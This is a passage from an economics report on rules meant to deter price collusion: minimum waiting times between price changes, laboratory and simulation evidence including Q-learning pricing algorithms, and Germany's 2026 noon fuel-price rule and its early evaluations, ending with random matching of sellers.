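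In April 2026 ESMA issued a call for evidence on the structure of European equity markets. According to Aldridge, it documents a shift between 2022 and 2025 from continuous trading on public exchanges towards closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and systematic internalisers, firms that fill clients' orders from their own holdings. ESMA asked whether efficient price formation now requires a change in the rules. As trading moves to venues that take their prices from the continuous market, fewer orders remain there to set those prices.

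## Minimum waiting times between price changes

A minimum waiting time requires a seller or trader to keep a posted price in force for a set period. In a batch auction everyone acts at the same moments, whereas under most waiting rules each seller chooses when its own waiting period starts. On stock exchanges, these rules are called minimum resting times. In retail, a waiting rule might allow a shop one price change a day, or restrict only price increases, as Germany's rule for motor fuel does.

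Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott, in *Minimum resting times vs. call markets and circuit breakers*, describe the aim of the exchange rules as softening flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes. The rules had nothing to do with collusion. In retail, timing rules are more closely linked to pricing software. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that competing algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level even when firms do not collude. Antitrust law cannot solve that problem, so MacKay and Weinstein propose regulating when and how firms set prices.

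### Two opposing effects

A waiting time delays punishment for undercutting. As the first section showed, the delay weakens the threat, but rarely by enough to stop patient sellers from colluding when they can see each other's prices.

Waiting times also have the opposite effect, because a price that must stay fixed is easier for rivals to see and respond to. Suppose a shop's software checks a rival's website once an hour. It will miss most ten-minute discounts, so the rival can win some customers without provoking a response. If every price must stay fixed for a day, the software will catch every cut, and the shop will know that the low price will still be there when its own new price takes effect.

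On exchanges, even the first effect is doubtful. A resting time stops traders from cancelling an order, but not from adding a better one. If market makers A and B both ask 100.05 for a share and A then asks 100.04, B can immediately post a new offer at 100.03 and leave its old one in place, so A's undercut gains no extra time. If anything, A is worse off because it cannot withdraw its own offer. To delay retaliation, a rule would have to stop traders from improving their prices, which would be undesirable on an exchange.

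### Why a slower market can help a cartel

The case for speed as an enemy of collusion comes from markets where firms cannot see what their rivals are doing. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove that two firms selling the same good cannot collude at all, in the limit, under three conditions:

- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
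- The firms can change their output quickly in response.
- The market price depends only on total supply, so it doesn't reveal which firm produced too much.

As in Green and Porter's model, the firms see only a noisy price. Each holds its output fixed for an interval of length Δ and then looks at the average price over that interval. The noise in this average has variance σ²/Δ, so it is larger when the interval is shorter, because random movements have less time to cancel out.

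In their numerical example, the expected price is 1 minus total output, production costs nothing, the interest rate is 10% a year and σ is 0.03. If the firms split the monopoly output, each produces 1/4, the expected price is 0.50 and each earns 0.125. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium each produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. The most tempting way to cheat on the monopoly plan is to expand from 1/4 to 3/8, which lowers the expected price to 0.375. How visible that is depends on the interval:

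| Output decisions | Standard deviation of the average price | Fall in price from cheating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.03 | 4.2 |
| 100 times a year | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Daily | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Cheating is obvious when firms make decisions yearly but barely noticeable when they make them daily, although a firm also gains much less from cheating for a day than for a year. The proof depends on whether the gain from cheating or its visibility shrinks faster as decisions become more frequent.

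The gain from cheating for one interval is proportional to the interval's length, Δ. The threat of a price war deters cheating only if cheating raises the probability of one by an amount that is also proportional to Δ. The most efficient test is to start a price war whenever the average price falls below a cutoff, but its false-alarm rate shrinks only about as fast as the square root of Δ. If the interval becomes 100 times shorter, the profit from colluding for one interval falls by a factor of 100, while the false-alarm rate falls by a factor of only about 10. For a short enough interval, mistaken price wars eliminate all the profit from collusion.

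Colluding firms cannot get around daily noise by judging the average price over a month, because they see prices during the month. After two weeks of lucky high prices, a firm can overproduce with little risk of triggering the price war. After two weeks of low prices, both firms want to cut back to avoid a price war, and each expects the other to bear part of the cost. Knowing this, both overproduce from the start.

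Colluding firms also cannot replace price wars with transfers from the guilty firm to the innocent one, because the price does not show which firm cheated. Suppose the firms take turns as sole producer, and a low price extends the current producer's turn to compensate it for secret sales by the idle firm. The producer can then lengthen its own turn by producing more to push the price down. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that payments between the firms do not sustain collusion either, except in some cases where a firm is already producing at full capacity.

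Collusion therefore works best when firms move at an intermediate speed, because cheating stays profitable for too long if they move very rarely, and false alarms ruin the scheme if they move very often. In the example, firms that decide 100 times a year can raise their profits by at most 1.5% above the Nash level, compared with 12.5% under a perfect cartel, and they could earn more by deciding once a year.

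The lysine cartel fits this account. Its members, which produced an amino acid used in animal feed, first agreed on a target price. When prices fell, the European producers blamed the American firm ADM, but nobody could prove anything from the price alone. The cartel then had a trade association collect each firm's output figures every month, and a firm that had sold more than its share was supposed to buy from those that had sold less. The figures identified the offender and gave members clear information once a month, in place of the continuous but noisy information they got from prices.

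A legal minimum waiting time between price changes could help two firms collude. The firms would settle on an intermediate speed if they could choose openly, but if each can choose in secret, each picks the fastest available so that it can react to the latest price, and collusion collapses. A regulator that forbids fast reactions removes this problem. Sannikov and Skrzypacz include limits on how quickly firms can adjust in their list of arrangements that may help collusion. Publishing market data late can also help, because the noise averages out before anyone acts.

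Their result fits commodities sold through private contracts much better than posted retail prices. Rivals can read an online shop's price on its website, so there is no noise to average out. Collusion can also survive fast reactions if cheating sometimes produces a sudden, distinct piece of bad news instead of a slight drift in the price.

### A laboratory test

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) tested whether collusion peaks at intermediate waiting times in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, an experiment with 96 students at Tilburg University. The students were paired, and each ran a firm that produced either 3 or 4 units. The price was 12 minus the pair's total output, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. Each student could expect 2 points per period if both produced 3, and nothing if both produced 4. If one produced 4 and the other 3, the first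 could expect 4 points and the second a loss of 1.

Students saw the price but never their partner's output. An extra unit lowered the expected price by 1, less than the typical shock. Students could change output every period, every second period or every third, depending on their group. The standard deviation of the average shock between decisions was therefore 1.3, about 0.9 or about 0.75, respectively. After each block of one, two or three periods, the match continued with a probability of 0.90, 0.82 or 0.74, so matches had a similar expected length in all three groups. Each student played seven matches, each with a new partner.

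The researchers chose these numbers so that rational players could sustain collusion only with the two-period wait. Even then, players must produce 3 until the average price falls below a cutoff between about 4.76 and 5.06, then produce 4 for the rest of the match. With a one-period wait, any cutoff strict enough to deter cheating also triggers punishment too often when no one has cheated. Collusion fails with a three-period wait because a cheater profits for too long before the others can respond.

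Over the whole experiment, students chose the low output 24.7% of the time with a one-period wait, 25.4% with two periods and 20.5% with three. None of these differences is statistically significant. In the early matches, cooperation was highest in the one-period group, where students could react every period, as intuition suggests. With experience, the share of students who began a match by cooperating fell by about five percentage points per match in the one-period group and slightly less in the three-period group, but held steady in the two-period group. The two-period group was also the only one in which beginning a match cooperatively became more profitable with experience.

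From the fourth match on, cooperation was significantly higher with a two-period wait than with a three-period wait. It was also higher than with a one-period wait, but that difference was not significant. The evidence that long waits hurt collusion is therefore stronger than the evidence that short waits do. With only four independent groups per waiting time, the test could have missed a real effect of short waits. The experiment does show that faster reactions lose their usual advantage in sustaining cooperation when signals are noisy. Bigoni and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Friedman and Oprea in which players saw each other's moves perfectly. In that experiment, faster reactions steadily raised cooperation, from almost none when players could move only once to a median of 90% when they could move almost continuously.

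To use a waiting time against a cartel, a regulator would therefore need to know how well the firms can monitor each other and which side of the hump the market is on. On these results, lengthening the wait from one period to two does not help and may do harm.

### Taking turns

Where sellers can see each other's prices, the order in which they change them matters as much as the length of the wait. In 1988 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed a market in which two sellers take turns setting prices. Each price lasts two periods, and the rival sets its own price halfway through. When choosing a price, each seller considers only the price to which the other is currently committed.

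Sellers with no memory can punish an undercut if they take turns setting prices, because the undercut is still in force when the rival replies. They could not do so if they moved simultaneously. In an example with two sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to produce, prices are set in steps of one sixth, and all buyers go to the cheaper seller, buying 1 − *p* units in total at price *p*. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1/2, each earns 0.125 per period. If seller A cuts its price to 1/3, it earns 0.222 that period. In the next period A is stuck at 1/3, B charges 1/6, and A sells nothing. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, keeping its price at 1/2 would have been worth 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.125, or 0.244, to A over the same two periods.

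Charging 1/6 earns B 0.139 immediately, compared with 0.111 for matching A's price, so B would undercut A even without intending to punish it. Because of the commitment, B's ordinary wish to win customers deters A from cutting its price. But with very small price steps, A's first cut would earn nearly 0.25, slightly more than A gives up over the two periods, so deterrence would depend on how long prices stayed low afterwards.

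Maskin and Tirole found two kinds of equilibrium for sellers who care enough about the future. In one, both hold a steady high price because each expects a price war if it undercuts. In the other, prices follow an Edgeworth cycle. The sellers undercut each other step by step until further cuts are too costly, then one jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. Average prices in such a cycle are well above cost.

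In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) put Q-learning algorithms into this market. Each algorithm chose among seven prices and reacted only to its rival's current price. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 pairs had reached a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither algorithm could gain by changing its strategy. Of these, 241 had settled at the monopoly price. When Klein forced one algorithm in those pairs to undercut, prices spiralled downwards for a few periods and then jumped back. The algorithm that undercut lost money overall.

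With 25 prices to choose from, the algorithms almost never reached an equilibrium. Most pairs fell into Edgeworth cycles, and average profits stayed above the benchmark. The same algorithm always raised its price to restart the cycle, at its own expense, while the other kept undercutting and often earned about half the monopoly profit.

These results need the same caution as other Q-learning experiments. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this literature, concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. A waiting rule would make those timescales even longer.

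Klein suggests that a regulator could prevent collusion in this market by making firms change their prices at exactly the same time. An algorithm that sees only its rival's current price would then have nothing to respond to. This works only if the algorithms don't remember past prices. In Calvano and colleagues' study, algorithms that set prices simultaneously but remembered the previous period's prices still colluded.

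### Sellers with unequal speeds

Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices from five large online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but the intervals differed, so the retailers did not take orderly turns. The faster firms appeared to use automated pricing rules. The published version (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple rules of this kind can raise prices even if the firms do not collude.

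Their later work describes a harsher possibility. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), one seller has fast software and the other can change its price only at the start of each period, say once a day. The events of a day run as follows:

1. Both sellers post prices in the morning.
2. The fast seller's software reads the slow seller's price. If that price is the one the fast seller wants its rival to charge, the software does nothing.
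3. If it is any other price, the software switches to whatever price is most profitable against it.
4. The slow seller cannot respond until the next morning.

The slow seller in this model cares only about today's profit, so it could never take part in ordinary tacit collusion. It still charges a high price, because the fast seller would respond to a lower one almost at once and take back most of the extra customers. The fast seller is also tempted to undercut the slow seller's high price in the morning, but it commits itself to its pricing rule for many days by reprogramming its software only rarely.

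Brown and MacKay give an example with linear demand and no production costs:

| Situation | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Commitment but no speed advantage | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Instant reaction but no commitment | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Instant reaction and full commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |
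| Perfect collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Speed and commitment each have little effect alone, but together they roughly double prices, and buyers can end up worse off than under a perfect cartel. The slow seller earns 0.76, barely more than under competition, so nearly all the extra profit goes to its faster rival.

The slow seller needn't understand how the fast software responds to its prices. Brown and MacKay also consider a slow seller that tries different prices and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. Because the fast software lowers its own price after every cut, cutting prices seems to attract few customers, and the slow seller learns to charge more. In simulations for the current version of their paper, prices converged rapidly when the slow seller learned this way.

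The fast seller's power comes from its speed relative to its rival, so a market rule that slowed both sellers by the same proportion would change little, while one that equalised their speeds would remove most of the price increase. In the example, removing the speed advantage but keeping full commitment would lower prices from 1.93 and 2.15 to 1.14 and 1.05.

Limiting how often sellers can change prices does not necessarily make them equally fast. One software provider sells a basic version that updates prices hourly and a premium version that reacts within 90 seconds. Suppose a marketplace limits every seller to one change an hour but lets each choose when to make it. A seller with the premium version can wait for its rival's hourly change and reply 90 seconds later, and the rival then cannot respond for another 58.5 minutes. To remove this advantage, the marketplace would have to make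 all changes take effect at the same time and keep new prices hidden until then. The interval between changes could then be short.

A rule that slows only some sellers may do harm. Brown and MacKay cite work by Byrne and colleagues on a petrol retailer that could no longer quickly observe and react to its rivals' prices after a legal settlement. Byrne and colleagues found that differences in pricing frequency raised prices.

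Marketplaces could require all sellers to change prices on the same schedule, since they already control how often sellers can change prices and which software they can connect. But they probably would not want to. In Brown and MacKay's model, a platform that puts sellers' profits first does better by letting some sellers change prices faster than others, and a platform that also sells its own goods has reason to keep the speed advantage for itself.

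### The cost of standing still

On an exchange, the drawback of a waiting rule is that traders cannot withdraw offers when news arrives. The snipers described in the previous section can therefore always trade on a market maker's outdated offers before the market maker can withdraw them, even if the snipers are slow.

Suppose that, for one in twenty offers to sell a share, news raises the share's value by 20 cents before an ordinary buyer arrives. A market maker racing one equally fast sniper manages to cancel its offer first in half of these cases, and breaks even by asking about half a cent more than the share is worth. If it is not allowed to cancel, it has to ask a full cent more than the share is worth, and ordinary buyers pay the extra half cent or so.

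In 2012, while the European Union was revising its main law on securities trading, known as MiFID II, the European Parliament's economic affairs committee voted that orders should stand for 500 milliseconds before traders could cancel them, the trade magazine The Trade reported. The British government had meanwhile commissioned an academic review of computer trading, called Foresight. In the Government Office for Science's *Economic impact assessments on MiFID II policy measures related to computer trading* (2012), the economists Oliver Linton, Maureen O'Hara and Jean-Pierre Zigrand found the idea "conceptually attractive" but warned that it would expose market makers to losses on stale orders.

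They also objected that the rule would interfere with hedging across markets. A firm may offer a share in London because it can buy a closely related contract in Frankfurt at a known price. If the Frankfurt price moves, the firm needs to change its London offer at once. If it can't, it will offer fewer shares or charge more, and prices in the two cities will take longer to align. The review's final report said it was "doubtful" that resting times would be a step in the right direction, according to Markets Media's *U.K. Study Rejects EU Plans to Curb HFT*. It supported trading halts in emergencies and a coherent policy on tick sizes instead. The law that the EU adopted in 2014 left out the 500-millisecond rule.

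Shops face a milder version of the same problem, because buyers don't empty their shelves within a second of a rise in wholesale prices. But a seller that must hold its price for a day still risks a rise in its costs during that time, and may charge more from the start to cover that risk. The extra margin it needs increases with the length of the wait and the volatility of its costs.

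## Germany's limit of one fuel-price rise a day

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The rule imposes a waiting time on price rises only, in a market where many sellers set prices with software.

The government adopted the limit in response to a price shock. At the end of February, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil trade passes. By mid-March, petrol in Germany cost about €2.20 a litre and diesel about €2.30, according to Gregor's *High Noon* (2026). On 11 March the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, announced that Germany would copy a rule from Austria, and parliament passed the law two weeks later. According to the first evaluation of the rule, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* by Jung, Schildknecht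 and colleagues (2026), its stated aims were more transparency and fewer short-term price spikes; they did not include curbing algorithmic collusion.

The German fuel market has several features that help sellers collude. Six companies make 84% of sales. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change almost immediately to a database at the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority. Apps show these prices to drivers, but competitors can see them too. Over the following years, stations changed their prices more and more often. Before the limit of one rise a day, the typical station changed its prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight Edgeworth cycles, each a sharp increase followed by gradual cuts.

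### Pricing software and margins before the rule

The best-known field evidence on algorithmic pricing comes from the same market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how margins changed at stations that adopted it.

Nobody outside the industry knew which stations used the software or when they had started. The researchers therefore looked for dates when a station's behaviour changed abruptly in ways typical of automated pricing, such as more frequent price changes. Most of these breaks fell around when the software became widely available.

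Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software in response to local market changes that also affect its margin. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station. A national brand is unlikely to choose its software because of conditions at one station, so margin changes that follow the brand's decision are more likely to result from the software.

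Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported in an earlier version of the study that margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted the software. In a talk summarised by MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, Daniel Ershov, one of the researchers, put the increase at 30% in markets with two or three stations where every station had adopted it.

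The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since stations without competitors should also have gained if it had only predicted demand better. Punishment was not necessarily the mechanism. Simple rules for reacting to rivals can raise prices without collusion, as Brown and MacKay showed for online retailers. In a competition-law article about the study, Clark and Ershov (2023) also discuss the possibility that competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier.

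### What a one-way rule does to undercutting

Suppose stations A and B each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre. A cuts its price by 2 cents and wins half of B's customers until B's software matches the cut 15 minutes later. In those 15 minutes, A sells 37.5 litres at a margin of 8 cents instead of 25 litres at 10 cents, so it earns €3.00 instead of €2.50. After that, both stations sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, and A earns €2 an hour less than before the cut.

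Without the rule, the low price lasts only until one station raises it and the other follows. Under the rule, it lasts at least until noon. If sales are the same at every hour and nobody cuts further, the time of day decides whether undercutting pays:

| Time of A's cut | A's gain before B responds | A's loss from then until noon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. | €0.50 | €45.50 |
| 8 p.m. | €0.50 | €31.50 |
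| 11 a.m. | €0.50 | €1.50 |
| 11.30 a.m. | €0.50 | €0.50 |

As in Maskin and Tirole's model, B doesn't need a plan to punish A, because it earns €8 an hour by matching the cut and only €5 by keeping its old price.

For most of the day, then, the rule makes collusion easier to sustain. It prolongs the low prices that follow A's cut without giving A more time to profit from it, because B can still respond at once. As on an exchange, a rule could delay B's response only by blocking price cuts that buyers want.

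In the last half hour before noon, the effect reverses. A loses almost nothing by cutting its price at 11.45, because both stations can soon raise their prices again. B could punish the cut by keeping its own price low after noon, but would then be stuck with that price for a whole day. The rule should therefore produce high prices in the afternoon and low ones in the late morning, even if the stations were colluding for most of the day.

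The rule also gives stations a fixed time, noon, to end a price war. Previously, one station had to raise its price first and lose customers while it waited for the others to follow, as one algorithm always did in Klein's simulations. Now each station knows that its rivals will either raise their prices at noon or have to wait until the next day. A station that raises its price too far can lower it within minutes, but one that raises it too little must wait 24 hours to raise it again, so raising it too far is safer. Gregor warned after the first day that the rule could make it easier for stations to align their prices without an agreement. Andreoli-Versbach and Franck found in 2015 that infrequent, large price changes helped firms coordinate in the Italian petrol market.

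A station has a reason to start high even without competitors. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, models a single seller that sets a price at noon and can only keep or lower it later. Suppose fuel costs the station nothing and it sells 6 − *p* units at price *p* when demand is high and 4 − *p* when demand is low. Its most profitable price is 3 when demand is high and 2 when demand is low. If demand is low at noon but has a 50% chance of being high later, the station charges 2.33 at noon because it can't raise the price later. If demand does turn out high, it still charges 2.33 instead of 3. The average price is 2.25 with or without the rule, and buyers gain slightly overall.

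The result changes if demand varies more. If the station sells 8 − *p* units when demand is high and 2 − *p* when it is low, its preferred prices are 4 and 1. It now charges 4 at noon even when demand is low, which raises the average price from 1.75 to 3.25 and harms buyers. Nobody buys at 4 while demand is low, so the average price rises in this model only because the station would rather sell nothing for a while than give up the chance of a high price later. That is unrealistic for a German petrol station. The reason for starting high is still plausible, and Denter expects it to hold with several sellers, but calls the rule's net effect under competition an open question.

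Obradovits (2012), in *Austrian-style gasoline price regulation*, models competition between two sellers over two periods, with consumers who search for a good price. Under the rule, the sellers shift their prices between the periods in a way that leaves their total expected profit unchanged. Consumers can still be worse off, because some delay buying in the hope of a lower price, and waiting is inconvenient.

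### Austria and Western Australia

Austria introduced its rule in 2009, allowing increases only at midnight, and moved the time to noon in 2011. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021), in *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act*, estimated the rule's effect with a synthetic control, an artificial "Austria without the rule" built to match Austria's earlier prices, and found that prices fell, especially for petrol. According to Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2026), in *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise*, this effect faded over time. However, a 2025 study that Breiderhoff and Dewenter wrote with Bernhardt found no significant effect in 2009 but lower prices after the 2011 revision.

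The revision is hard to evaluate because, around the same time, Austria launched an official website that shows drivers prices only for the cheapest stations nearby. Any fall in prices after 2011 could be due to the website. Germany copied the noon rule without this feature.

Haucap and Müller found in 2012 that the Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits in laboratory markets, as Denter notes. Experiments can isolate the rule's effect from other influences in a real fuel market, but their participants lack the years of experience and pricing software that petrol companies have. The Austrian evidence as a whole is compatible with a modest fall in prices or with no lasting effect.

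Western Australia tried a stricter rule in 2001. Stations had to set one price a day and could neither raise nor cut it for 24 hours. Unlike the German rule, this does delay punishment, by up to a day. Prices fell at first, apparently because the rule disrupted coordination between sellers. But they adapted, and Breiderhoff and Dewenter conclude from a 2009 study by Zhongmin Wang that the rule ultimately did little beyond reducing price fluctuations. The arithmetic in the first section also implies that so short a delay would have little effect.

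### The first month in Germany

On the first day of the German rule, the average number of price changes per station fell from about 20 to between six and seven. Gregor found that between noon and 3 p.m. that day, petrol cost 6 cents a litre more than it had 24 hours earlier, and diesel 4 cents more.

Petrol was also 5 cents more expensive between midnight and 3 a.m., before the first noon increase. Stations may have raised their prices late the previous evening because they knew they couldn't do so again until noon. But oil prices were volatile that spring, so comparing two days can't establish this.

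Jung and colleagues, from the economic research institute ZEW and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), used a longer period, from 18 March to 15 April. They took prices from the official database for about 15,000 stations and subtracted taxes, fees and the three-day average wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region. They call the remainder the retail margin, although it also has to cover costs such as transport.

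They use an interrupted time series. They project forward the level and trend of margins from the two weeks before the rule, and treat the jump on 1 April as the rule's effect. Their estimates allow for differences between stations, days of the week, public holidays and school holidays.

Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on which of these adjustments the estimate includes. At 6 cents a litre, a driver buying 50 litres pays €3 more, or about €3.60 with value-added tax. The margin increase peaked at roughly 8 cents in the first week and then settled just below 6. Diesel margins rose by 2.3 to 3.1 cents, which is not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as for petrol.

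The increase in petrol margins varied by region and by size of chain:

| Group of stations | Estimated rise in petrol margin |
|---|---|
| Independents and chains with fewer than 50 stations | 6.5 to 7.0 cents |
| Chains with 50 to 399 stations | about 0.3 cents less than small chains |
| Chains with 400 or more stations | about 0.8 cents less than small chains |
| Western Germany | 5.1 to 6.0 cents |
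| Southern Germany | 1.2 to 1.3 cents more than the west |
| Eastern Germany | 0.7 to 0.9 cents more than the west |
| Northern Germany | similar to the west |

The south stood out more for diesel, with margins rising 2.4 cents more than in the west. Jung and colleagues suggest that large chains raised margins less because the competition authority watches them more closely, and that higher incomes in the south make drivers there more willing to pay. They did not test either explanation. These differences are also small compared with the increase of at least five cents in every group.

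The timing of low prices changed as the incentives would suggest, with prices highest from noon to 4 p.m. and lowest from about 7 a.m. until noon. Jung and colleagues describe margins as lower in the morning, but their hourly estimates compare each hour's change with the change at midnight. The change in the petrol margin was about 5 cents smaller at 7 a.m. than at midnight. If the midnight change was close to the average increase of about 6 cents, the margin at 7 a.m. was still slightly higher than before the rule. This would fit Denter's simpler comparison of petrol prices, in which the average price was higher at every hour in the two weeks after the rule than in the two weeks before, although crude oil had become about a cent cheaper.

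### How much of the increase the rule explains

The main weakness of the evaluation is that the rule took effect throughout Germany on the same day, so there were no unaffected German stations for comparison. Anything else that raised margins in early April would look like an effect of the rule.

Part of the rise in petrol margins could be a delayed effect of the war, as stations caught up with higher costs. Jacob Schildknecht, who co-wrote the study, explains in ZEW's press release *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* that diesel prices had already risen sharply before the rule, while petrol prices were slower to adjust. Fuel prices also tend to follow oil prices up quickly and down slowly, a pattern economists call "rockets and feathers", so margins widen when wholesale prices ease.

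Another is Easter, since Good Friday fell on 3 April, two days after the rule began. Paha and Siebert (2026) found that on the Thursday before, petrol cost just under 3 cents a litre more than on Wednesday and diesel over 4 cents more, with a similar rise from Friday to Saturday. They could not separate the effect of the holiday from that of the new rule either. Jung and colleagues adjusted for holidays, but all the Easter days fell after 1 April, which makes the adjustment less reliable. Easter may explain some of the first week's peak, but it is less likely to explain why margins were still nearly 6 cents higher in the second week.

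The law that introduced the noon rule also gave the Bundeskartellamt more power over fuel companies. According to Breiderhoff and Dewenter, companies now have to show that their costs justify their prices, whereas previously the authority had to prove that prices were excessive. If this change had any effect in the first two weeks, it should have held prices down, so it can't explain higher margins.

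The average posted price can also differ from the average price drivers pay. If many drivers moved their visits to the late morning, they paid less than the average posted price. The evaluation has no data on hourly fuel sales.

There is reasonable evidence that the rule did not lower petrol margins in its first two weeks, and weaker evidence that it raised them by as much as 6 cents. It is unclear whether collusion played any part. Denter's argument about keeping room for later applies to a station without competitors, whereas coordination requires at least two stations. Splitting the results by number of local competitors, as Assad and colleagues did for pricing software, would help distinguish these explanations, but Jung and colleagues split them only by region, chain size and hour.

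Two weeks also gives people and software little time to adapt. At six or seven price changes a day, a station makes fewer than 100 in that period, while the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed tens of thousands of periods to adjust to a new opponent. Commercial software may learn faster or follow fixed rules, but its behavior in early April may be a poor guide to how it prices now. In Western Australia, the short-run and long-run effects were quite different.

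No published evaluation appears to cover a longer period with a comparable method. Such a study would be difficult because the government also cut fuel taxes by 17 cents a litre for two months, until 1 July. The industry association en2x says in *Ende des „Tankrabatts“* (2026) that its members passed on the full cut. Express reported in *Gesetz passiert Parlament* (2026) that a second cut of about 17 cents was due on 1 October. A researcher could compare German stations with those across the border, but would have to separate the effects of the tax changes from those of the noon rule.

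### Compliance and calls for repeal

The federal government's first assessment, published in June, found six to seven price changes a day and steadier prices, though apparently not lower ones, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, a trade magazine report. Steadiness is the main point in the rule's favour, because drivers no longer have to guess which of seven or eight daily low points they have caught, and anyone who can fill up before noon knows when to go.

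Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reported in September that stations had nevertheless broken the rule thousands of times. Some cases were technical errors or increases a few minutes after noon, but the Bundeskartellamt also recorded serious violations in the first weeks. Stations must report an increase to the Bundeskartellamt's database within five minutes, so late increases are easy to detect. But the authority cannot fine stations itself, because the 16 federal states enforce the rule.

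By September, stations were changing prices eight times a day on average, compared with 22 before the rule, according to Justus Haucap, the director of DICE and a co-author of the evaluation. He said drivers were not necessarily paying less, and that some stations had changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn such large margins at night. The motoring club ADAC found a gap of 17 cents between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices, wider than before the rule. Drivers on long journeys who have to refuel at midday pay the most. Ramona Pop, the head of the national consumer federation, objected in April that the cheapest time, late morning, is inconvenient for most people with jobs.

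Opposition also came from independent petrol stations, whose margins had apparently risen most. In a survey by their association, just over two thirds wanted to abolish the rule completely, according to *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026), a news agency report from August. This would be surprising if independents were still earning an extra 6 or 7 cents a litre. The gain may have faded after April, or lost sales and the trouble of complying may have outweighed it.

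On 25 September the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, was due to consider a motion from Schleswig-Holstein to abolish the rule. The state's transport minister, Claus Ruhe Madsen, argued that the rule had brought no noticeable relief and that stations were using the noon increase to build a buffer for the rest of the day. ADAC also called for abolition. The Bundesrat cannot repeal a federal law without the Bundestag, and no repeal had been reported by early December. The law requires the economy ministry to evaluate the rule and report to the Bundestag one year after its introduction, in spring 2027.

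## Random matching of competitors

Random matching changes how often two sellers meet, whereas waiting rules change how soon one can respond to the other's undercut. If a platform draws a new pair of sellers for every sale, a seller that loses business to an undercut will rarely face the same competitor again and so has few chances to retaliate.

Most of the theory about random matching is about how people who keep changing partners can cooperate. The rule is meant to prevent cooperation between sellers, so a regulator has to use the results to find the conditions under which cooperation fails.

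### The chance of meeting again

Take the earlier example, in which each seller earns 10 under collusion, 15 when it undercuts and 6 at the one-shot Nash price. Suppose a platform pairs 20 sellers at random in every period. Sellers recognise each other, and only the victim punishes, by charging the Nash price whenever it meets the undercutter again. The undercutter still gains 5, but it now loses 4 in only one later period out of 19, on average. Collusion holds if

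5 ≤ (4/19) × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.96,

compared with 5/9 for a fixed pair.

With δ at 0.95, this punishment fails in a market of more than 16 sellers. At a discount rate of 10% a year and one meeting a day, it fails only if the market has more than 2,900 sellers.

The calculation also assumes that other sellers don't learn about the undercut. If they all see and punish it, the undercutter earns 6 in every later period, and the threshold falls back to 5/9.

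### How punishment can spread

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that sellers can punish undercutting even if they cannot recognise each other. In the simplest scheme, each seller charges the high price until it meets a seller charging the low one, and from then on charges the low price to everyone. Low prices then spread from seller to seller, and the undercutter soon faces them even from sellers it has never met. With 20 sellers, about 4 are charging the low price after two periods, 7 after three, 12 after four and 17 after five.

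Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, derived a formula for how patient players must be for this threat to work. It rests on the share of future meetings, with later ones discounted, in which an undercutter still finds a rival charging the high price. In the example, the undercutter earns 15 in those meetings and 6 in the others, so undercutting pays only if the share exceeds 4/9. Their formula gives roughly these thresholds:

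| Number of sellers | Lowest δ if only the victim punishes | Lowest δ if punishment spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.996 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.9996 | 0.946 |

The number of infected sellers nearly doubles each period while few are infected, so having ten times as many sellers delays the price war by only about three periods. Wolitzky (2022) explains in the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* that, in general, punishment by the victim alone requires (1 − δ) × *N* to be small, where *N* is the number of players, whereas contagion requires only (1 − δ) × log *N* to be small. If contagion works, enlarging the pool of sellers does little to stop collusion.

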